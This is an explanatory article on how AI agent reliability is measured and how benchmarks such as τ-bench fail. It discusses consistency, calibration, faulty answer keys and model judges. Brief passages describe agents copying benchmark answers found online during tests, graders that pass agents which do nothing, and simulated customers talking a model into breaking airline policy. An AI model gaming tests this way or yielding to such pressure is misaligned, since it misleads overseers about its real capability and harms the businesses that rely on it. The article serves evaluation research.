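Pass^k doesn't measure how many resources a success used or how much harm a failure caused. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton propose a wider set of measures. Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't yet fit agents, which face an open-ended range of requests and have no agreed definition of failure. They instead borrow four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

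| Dimension | Formula | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | R_con = (C_out + C_traj + C_res) / 3 | The same outcome, similar steps and similar costs in every run |
| Robustness | R_rob = (R_fault + R_env + R_prompt) / 3 | Equal accuracy despite tool faults, changed formats and rephrased requests |
| Predictability | R_pred = 1 − (1/T) Σ (qᵢ − yᵢ)² | Confidence q that is close to the outcome y (1 for success, 0 for failure) |
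| Safety | R_saf = 1 − P(violation) × E(severity, given a violation) | Few and mild violations of the rules |

All scores run from 0 to 1. The three parts of robustness are the ratios defined earlier, capped at 1. Overall reliability is the average of the first three dimensions.

Outcome consistency comes from each task's success rate pₜ over repeated runs:

C_out = (1/T) Σ (2pₜ − 1)².

A task scores 1 for consistency if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, so the score is useful only alongside the success rate. A task the agent completes in three runs out of five scores only 0.04. The score also tends to be too high when there are few runs. An agent with a 50% chance of succeeding at each task in each run would score about 0.2 on average over five runs, although its true consistency is zero.

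The other measures of consistency compare the kinds of action the agent took on each run, their order, and the resources it used. The value of a fixed order is debatable, because an assistant may serve the customer equally well whether it looks up the booking before or after searching for flights. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and let developers leave out the measure of order.

An earlier measure, by Song and colleagues in 2025, covers only whether a model writes the same call each time. If the most frequent call appears F₁ times in N runs and the next most frequent F₂ times, stability is (F₁ − F₂) / (N − F₂). If three of five calls are identical and the other two match each other, stability is (3 − 2) / (5 − 2), or 0.33. This measure can be calculated without knowing the correct answer, but a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a perfect score.

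### Knowing when it will fail

An agent that fails unpredictably would still be useful if it could warn the airline that it might have failed. Rabanser and colleagues therefore asked each agent after every task to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. *Calibration* measures whether confidence matches the success rate, for example whether tasks rated 80 succeed 80% of the time. *Discrimination* is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure.

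An agent can be well calibrated without being able to tell its successes from its failures, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose an assistant succeeds on 70% of requests and always reports 70% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but the airline can't use its reports to decide which bookings to check. A second assistant with the same success rate reports 95% confidence for every success and 30% for every failure. Its figures are less well calibrated because the actual success rates at those levels are 100% and 0%, but the airline could find every mistake by reviewing the low-confidence bookings. The predictability formula, known as the Brier score, gives the first assistant 0.79 and the second 0.97.

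### What the Princeton study found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They used 26 airline tasks without known errors from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that search the web and work with files. Each agent attempted each task five times. In further runs, they used five paraphrases of each request, injected tool faults with a probability of 20%, or changed the format of the tools.

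Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action on each run, but in a different order.

Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models, but discrimination improved only on τ-bench. Even there, most models' confidence didn't help in deciding which results to trust. Accepting only the tasks with the highest confidence usually worked no better than accepting tasks at random, though it helped modestly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7.

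Most models stayed close to their usual accuracy when tools failed or formats changed, but rephrasing the request caused more trouble, and models differed widely in how well they handled it. Rephrasing caused mostly small drops for leading models on τ-bench and much larger ones for several models on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's few tools limit the effect of a misunderstanding, whereas on GAIA a slightly different reading can lead a model to start a completely different web search.

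Models may have done well with the faults in the Princeton tests because those faults were easier to overcome than ToolMaze's permanent errors and wrong data, which would explain why the two results seem to conflict. The Princeton result therefore shows that models cope with ordinary interruptions, but it is little evidence of how they handle silent errors.

Newer models broke fewer rules on τ-bench. GPT-4o judged the conversations, and the violation it flagged most often was a wrong charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score so that averaging can't hide rare, severe violations. But the safety score is itself an average, so an agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks scores higher (0.99) than one that commits a minor violation in 10% (0.975).

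The small overall gain may already be out of date for some models. The study didn't include Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, which were much more consistent than GPT-5.4 on the Thinkingbox tasks. Claude Opus 5 either succeeded on every attempt or failed on every attempt for 68% of the tasks, and GPT-6 Astra did so for 75%, compared with 34% for GPT-5.4.

### Would better models make these measures redundant?

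Rabanser and colleagues argue that accuracy ensures reliability only when it is nearly perfect, in reply to the objection that researchers should simply make models more accurate. A model that solves every task is necessarily consistent, and it can be certain of success without ever being wrong. But they say that current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve.

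It is possible to calculate how near is near enough. If an agent's average over n runs per task is a, the share of tasks it solves every time is at least

1 − n(1 − a),

because each task outside that share has at least one failed run. With 20 runs, an average of 99% guarantees that the agent always solves at least 80% of the tasks. An average of 95% guarantees nothing, since every task could fail exactly once. The objection therefore holds for the telecom tasks of τ²-Bench, which the best models now solve about 99% of the time. It clearly fails for Thinkingbox, where two models with nearly the same average always solved 231 and 68 tasks.

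The objection applies more strongly to some of the Princeton measures than to others. An agent that always reports its average success rate as its confidence gets a predictability score of 0.76 if it succeeds 60% of the time and 0.95 if it succeeds 95% of the time, even though it can't tell its successes from its failures in either case. Part of the overall reliability score therefore rises with accuracy alone, which makes the small improvement over two years more striking.

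### Chance inside the model and the hardware

The most obvious cause of variation is sampling. A model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it calculates, so it may choose Saturday on one run and Sunday on the next. Small risks add up over a long task. An agent with a 99% chance of getting each of 50 decisions right gets all of them right only 61% of the time.

Developers can often turn sampling off by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick the most probable token. Rabanser and colleagues did this for every model that allowed it and still found low consistency, which they attribute partly to hardware. Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition can change the result. If a computer keeps only three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 from left to right, because each 0.4 disappears in rounding, but 101 if it adds the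 two small numbers first. A server that handles several customers' requests together may change the order of its sums depending on how busy it is. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in the sums can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ.

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, removed both sources of chance. Their agents operate a computer through its screen instead of calling functions, so the effect sizes may differ for tool calls, but the basic problem is the same. GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten.

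In one experiment, three small open models ran at temperature zero on software whose results don't depend on other customers' requests. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. Removing randomness makes a model repeat its most probable choice, even when that choice is wrong.

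The runs still differed from each other. Since the models now gave the same output for the same input, the differences probably began outside them, for example when a window opened more slowly. Even cosmetic changes to the screen lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 from 61.2% to 55.7%, while the scores of GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 changed so little that the differences could be due to chance.

### Vague instructions and changing plans

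Ambiguous requests also cause variation between runs. If a user asks for a "better" flight, the agent may choose the cheapest on one run and the fastest on another, and a test that accepts only one answer will pass only one of those runs.

To measure this, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had the instructions rewritten to state what the grading software would check. They then had a model review earlier runs of the same task and write a plan for the next ones. Each cell gives the average success rate, then pass^3.

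| Model | Original instructions | Clarified | Clarified, with a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% / 45.4% | 68.1% / 57.6% | 71.0% / 61.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% / 61.2% | 73.1% / 67.3% | 71.3% / 63.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% / 35.7% | 55.5% / 38.2% | 56.7% / 43.5% |

Clear instructions raised pass^3 for all three models, but mostly by making tasks easier to solve rather than making the models more consistent. GPT-5's pass^3 rose by 12.2 points and its average score by 10.5, so the gap between them hardly narrowed. For Kimi K2.5, the gap widened. The rewritten instructions also drew on knowledge of the grader that a real user wouldn't have, so some of the gain came from matching what the grader checked for.

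Feedback during the task helped more. GPT-5's pass^3 reached 63.2% when a simulated user explained what was wrong after each failed attempt and allowed up to five retries. When the user said only that the attempt had failed, it reached 55.7%, slightly below the result for clear instructions without retries. An agent may therefore gain more from asking what "better" means than from just trying again, though both kinds of retry depended on someone knowing that the first attempt had failed.

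The last cause is that a task can be done in several ways, some riskier than others. To change a hundred cells in a spreadsheet, an agent might click on each one or write a short script. The Princeton team's *Key Findings* for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard suggests that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task.

When the three small models wrote a plan before their first attempt and followed it on every run, only OpenCUA clearly increased the number of tasks it solved on all runs, compared with ordinary sampling. Plans based on earlier runs worked better for GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, and a second round of revision raised GPT-5's pass^3 to 65.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse with plans than without them. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect this was because Claude often used code, whose effects the reviewing model couldn't see on the screen.

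These plans also relied on knowing which earlier runs had succeeded. An airline could find this out by testing the assistant on a copy of its booking system. For a routine rebooking, the airline could then program the most reliable sequence of tool calls into ordinary software and use the model to interpret the customer's messages.

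## Whether the scores can be trusted

If an agent fails the same task 20 times out of 20, the task itself may be faulty. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts read 496 agent runs on four tool-use benchmarks and decide whether the agent had done what the user wanted. The experts disagreed with the official result in 92 runs, or 18.5%.

| Benchmark | How it grades | Agent | Runs | Wrong verdicts |
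|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, shop | Software checks the database and the agent's messages | Kimi K2.6 | 112 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | A model judge checks claims in the answer | MiniMax-M2.7 | 89 | 13.5% |
| BFCL version 4 | Software compares calls and simulated records | MiniMax-M2.7 | 200 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | A model judge rates the run | MiniMax-M2.7 | 95 | 30.5% |

Each row covers only one agent, and the same grader might be more or less accurate with another. Errors in opposite directions also cancel out, so a score can be off by less than the error rate. On the shop tasks, the software's error rate was 9.8%, but it failed eight runs that the experts passed and passed three that they failed, so Kimi K2.6's score was only about 4.5 points too low.

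The BFCL row shows that grading by software can be inaccurate. In a sample of 50 multi-turn tasks, the software marked 25 as failed, 20 of them because the simulated records differed from the reference. Sometimes the agent had left out an action, but in other cases the records differed only in punctuation or in a detail unrelated to the request.

### Faulty tasks

In one of τ-bench's airline tasks, a customer complains about a delayed flight. The airline's policy allows compensation for a delay only if the customer changes or cancels the booking, and this customer wants to do neither. But the answer key requires the agent to issue a $150 certificate, so an agent can pass only by breaking the policy.

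*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found this error in a review of every airline and shop task. Rabanser and colleagues report that this audit found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Many instructions were also too vague. Some told the simulated user to pay with "the credit card" when the customer had two on file and the benchmark accepted only one. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that these problems limited scores to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the shop tasks.

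They then corrected the answer keys, clarified the instructions and tested three models on both versions. The scores are averages over three runs.

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, repaired | Shop, original | Shop, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

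GPT-5 went from last place to first on the airline tasks, so faulty tasks can change which model looks best. Perhaps a model that follows the policy closely loses the most when the answer key contradicts the policy.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues audited the same 50 tasks in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), before they knew of the earlier work. They found 25 faulty tasks: nine had an answer key that broke the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Excluding these tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. Based on these two averages, the agents' average pass^5 on the faulty tasks was about 1.6%.

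Some of this rise could come from removing tasks that were hard but fair, because Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that almost every agent failed. This probably explains only a small part of the rise, since Cuadron and colleagues had reviewed all the tasks regardless of how agents did, and their list included 20 of the same 25. The two teams disagreed about nine tasks, so there is no single correct "clean" version.

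The Princeton group publishes leaderboards for both *τ-bench (airline, original)* and *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which keeps the 26 tasks without known errors. These are the averages for the 13 agents on each:

| Measure | All 50 tasks | 26 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 44% | 62% |
| Predictability | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Safety | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Consistency | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Robustness | 0.95 | 0.94 |

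Predictability rises because a wrong answer key makes a rightly confident agent look overconfident. Consistency doesn't rise on average, which makes sense because a task an agent can never pass counts as perfectly consistent.

In March 2026, Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, released repaired tasks as part of τ³-bench. The repairs correct wrong expected actions, clarify ambiguous instructions and tighten the grading. Many came from Amazon's audit and others from outside contributors, including Anthropic. Sierra reports more than 75 fixes on the project's code page, *tau2 bench*. Scores from before and after the repairs are therefore not comparable, even if both are labelled "τ-bench airline". OpenRouter probably used repaired tasks when it reported 80% for GPT-5.1 in November 2026, because that score is above the ceiling that Cuadron and colleagues estimated for the original tasks.

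### Passing by doing nothing

Many airline tasks test whether the agent refuses a request that the policy forbids, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that explains the policy leaves the database unchanged, but so does one that crashes or never replies. All three pass unless the task also requires certain text in the agent's messages.

According to *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026), a 2025 audit called the Agentic Benchmark Checklist reported that τ-bench counted empty responses as successes. Its successor, τ²-bench, has the same weakness. *Veritas* (2026) found that in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, the reference solution changes nothing and the grader can't tell a correct run from doing nothing. These tasks were counted separately from the 24 faulty tasks. An agent that did nothing could therefore score up to 48% on the airline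 tasks, more than the 35% that GPT-4o scored on the original version in 2024.

Correcting an answer key can make this problem worse. In the repaired version of the $150 task, the agent only has to look up the customer and the booking, so an agent that does nothing now leaves the database in the correct state.

The simplest remedy is to leave such tasks out. *Veritas* used candidate solutions to test the graders of 146 airline and banking tasks, and kept only 89 for its main analysis. But leaving tasks out also removes tests of whether an agent can refuse. Paired tasks, as in AgentAbstain, keep these tests without rewarding an agent that does nothing.

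### Simulated tools that don't work as described

Checking the records is reliable only if the simulated tools change them correctly. Across four benchmarks, Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 34 tools that are supposed to change records. They confirmed seven faults in the tools and one in a grader, and every benchmark had at least one fault.

The most serious case is MedAgentBench, which tests agents on simulated health records. When an agent tries to write to a record, the software replies that the request "executed successfully", but the record doesn't change. The benchmark's paper discloses this, but the agent isn't told, and the grader treats the reply as evidence that the write happened. MedAgentBench's scores for these tasks, which range from 0% to 71% across 12 models, therefore measure only whether an agent sent the right request. An agent that checked the record afterwards would find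 the old data and might send the request again.

The faults in τ²-bench seem to have done less harm. According to its description, the telecom domain's tool for adding mobile data requires an active phone line, but someone had disabled the check. When Bellibatlu and colleagues called the tool on a suspended line, it added 40 GB and charged the customer $80. None of the reference solutions uses the tool this way, so the fault may never have affected a published score.

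To test whether the fault could reverse a verdict, they took the 1,120 telecom tasks whose reference solution adds data and inserted steps that suspended the line beforehand and reactivated it afterwards. With the faulty tool, the grader passed all 1,120 runs. After they repaired the tool, it rejected the request to add data, and the grader failed all 1,120. The fault can therefore reverse a verdict, but these runs were constructed to trigger it and don't show how often a real agent would.

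One research team checked all 25 tools that change records in AgentDojo, which tests whether agents resist malicious instructions hidden in data. At least five don't do what their descriptions say. The number may be higher, because the checking software missed most of the faults the team planted to test it. In September 2026, the team sent its findings and repairs to the developers of three of the four benchmarks it checked. The fourth, MM-ToolSandbox, doesn't accept outside reports.

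### Mistakes by the simulated user

An agent can also fail because the simulated user strays from its instructions. In three of the faulty airline tasks that Kirgis and colleagues describe, the user books a new flight, confuses the direction of a flight, or cancels a booking instead of asking for a certificate. If the agent does what this user asks, its records don't match the answer key, so the benchmark marks it as failing.

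Simulated users often make mistakes. In *SEATauBench* (2026), GPT-5-mini handled 150 airline conversations in English with Qwen3-235B as the customer, and a model judge rated both sides. The judge found critical errors by the customer in 38 conversations (25%) and minor ones in another 48 (32%). Human reviewers found serious user errors in 13% of τ²-bench's airline conversations. The two studies used different simulated users and different reviewers, so the gap may not reflect a difference in simulation quality.

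Not every user error changes the result. In CAR-bench, mistakes by the simulated driver lowered GPT-5's scores by 6 to 9 points.

A simulated user could also follow its instructions and still not behave like a real customer. Real customers argue, but only some of τ-bench's tasks tell the user to keep pressing for an exception to the policy. Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 such tasks among the 25 they considered sound. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly the same pass^5, but the simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy about four times as often as Gemini. An airline with persistent customers would therefore have more trouble with GPT-4 Turbo than its pass^5 suggests.

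The most successful remedy so far is to give the simulated user less to invent. τ²-bench's telecom users, who can check the state of their phone with tools, made errors in far fewer conversations than its retail and airline users. ToolTurns checks each user message, and rewrites it if necessary, before the agent sees it. Both methods address mistakes in following instructions, but neither makes the simulated user more like a real customer.

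### Model judges

In the experts' review, the model judge for MCP-Atlas was right 87% of the time and the one for LiveMCPBench only 69%. LiveMCPBench's default software normally has a model write a new list of criteria for each run instead of using the steps that people wrote for the task. A model then judges the run against that list, so the same behaviour can pass under one list and fail under another. The default judge, GPT-4.1-mini, is also weaker than the one the benchmark's paper recommends.

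Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the full set of 95 tasks 23 times with the same setup. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. They varied at least as much as they would have if each task had been an independent draw with a 69.4% chance of success, which would give a standard deviation of about 4.7 points. If two models were tested once each, their scores would have to differ by about 15 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

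Some of this variation comes from the agent, which acted differently each time. To measure how much comes from the judge, researchers would have to grade the same recorded runs repeatedly.

Vaghasiya and colleagues propose combining both kinds of grading. In their benchmark, Tool-Veritas (unrelated to *Veritas*), software first checks whether the records are right. A model judge then assesses only what software can't, such as whether the agent explained itself adequately, and it can't overrule a failed check. In 420 runs by six models, this method agreed with experts 95.5% of the time. All 19 disagreements were runs that the experts passed and the benchmark failed. This is promising, but the tasks and most of the models differ from those in the audit, so the method might agree with experts less often on LiveMCPBench's tasks.

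Model judges can also narrow the search for faulty tasks, but a person still has to confirm what they find. When Kirgis and colleagues gave GPT-5 the records of failed airline runs, it found 23 of the 25 tasks that people had marked as faulty, but it also flagged 12 that people considered sound. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 and wrongly flagged nine.

### The same model in a different harness

A score depends on both the model and the software around it. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy in a Complex Dynamic Environment?* (2025) ran GPT-4o five times on each of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks with each method it compared. GPT-4o succeeded in 39.6% of runs with ReAct (in which the model writes out its reasoning and actions as text), 42.4% with ordinary function calling, and 45.2% with IRMA (which rewrites the model's input). The methods differed more in how many tasks GPT-4o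 solved in all five runs, which was 9 with ReAct, 10 with function calling and 15 with IRMA.

Scores can differ much more when several parts of the setup change at once. GPT-5 scored 45.3% on the original airline tasks in Cuadron and colleagues' test, where Claude Sonnet 4 played the user and conversations were limited to 30 turns. Its airline score on the τ²-bench leaderboard was 62.5%, although Cuadron and colleagues say τ²-bench had kept the same faulty tasks. The user model, turn limit, reasoning setting or other changes between the two versions could each explain part of the 17-point gap.

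A different harness doesn't always change the result, however. Inspect Evals, a separate implementation of τ²-bench, compared its own results for GPT-5 with those on the leaderboard:

| Domain | Inspect Evals | Standard error | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 82.5% | 3.6 points | 81.6% |
| Airline | 58.0% | 7.1 points | 62.5% |
| Telecom | 93.9% | 2.3 points | 95.8% |

All three differences are within one standard error, so a careful reimplementation can evidently reproduce a score. The airline figure is still imprecise because it comes from a single attempt at each of 50 tasks.

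### Leaked answers and saturated tests

Contamination means that a model or its harness has had access to test material in advance. It can enter through the harness even if the model's training data is clean. In December 2025, the Princeton group removed one agent from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the examples in the agent's prompt came from the test. An agent with web access can also find the answers during the test. Kirgis and colleagues describe agents that came across a benchmark's dataset online while researching a question and copied the answers.

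Faulty tasks can help expose contamination. A model that scores well above the estimated 70% ceiling on the original airline tasks must often match wrong answers in the key. A few matches could be luck, but a pattern of them would suggest that the model had seen the key.

Freshly generated tasks, like those in FuncBenchGen, prevent models from memorising the answers. Rabanser and colleagues similarly recommend that agent benchmarks use software to rename fields, reorder results or inject faults for each test. But automatically generated tasks can have faulty answer keys, as the low scores on DynamicMCPBench showed.

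Another problem is saturation, where the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them. AIMS's *tau2-bench*, an entry in a Stanford database of test results, marks the whole benchmark as saturated. This is clearly true of the telecom tasks, where the best models score about 99% and a few faulty tasks can therefore decide the ranking.

GPT-5.5 solved only 37.4% of Sierra's newer banking tasks, so they still leave plenty of room for improvement. Thinkingbox separates strong models by how many tasks they solve on every attempt, and ToolTurns by how many whole dialogues they complete. BFCL is less useful for distinguishing strong models. Version 4 was still in use in July 2026, when Vaghasiya and colleagues audited it, but even small models now do well on its simplest calls. The multi-turn tasks are harder, but their checker fails to flag some unnecessary actions and penalises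 agents that ask for confirmation.

### Before comparing two scores

A reader who finds two models' scores on the same benchmark should check the following:

1. *Are the tasks the same?* "τ-bench airline" can mean the original 50 tasks, Amazon's repaired version, Princeton's 26 clean tasks or the tasks in τ³-bench. If the versions differ, the scores aren't comparable.
2. *Is the setup the same?* This includes the prompts, the reasoning setting, the turn limit, and the models that play the user and judge the result. If the setups differ, the comparison is between two systems, not just two models.
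3. *Do both scores measure the same thing?* A pass^1 of 60% and a pass^5 of 40% could come from the same agent.
4. *Is the gap larger than chance would produce?* With a standard error of 7 points for each score, two models would have to differ by about 20 points. Comparing the models task by task can reveal smaller differences, because both then face the same easy and hard tasks.
5. *How good is the grader?* The most useful figures are its rate of agreement with people and the score of an agent that does nothing.

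If the run records are public, the reader can also look at the tasks that one model passed and the other failed, since only these contribute to the gap. An 8-point difference on 50 tasks is a net difference of four tasks. The experts in Vaghasiya and colleagues' audit needed about 11 minutes per run, so an afternoon may be enough to find out whether the better score comes from the model or the grader.
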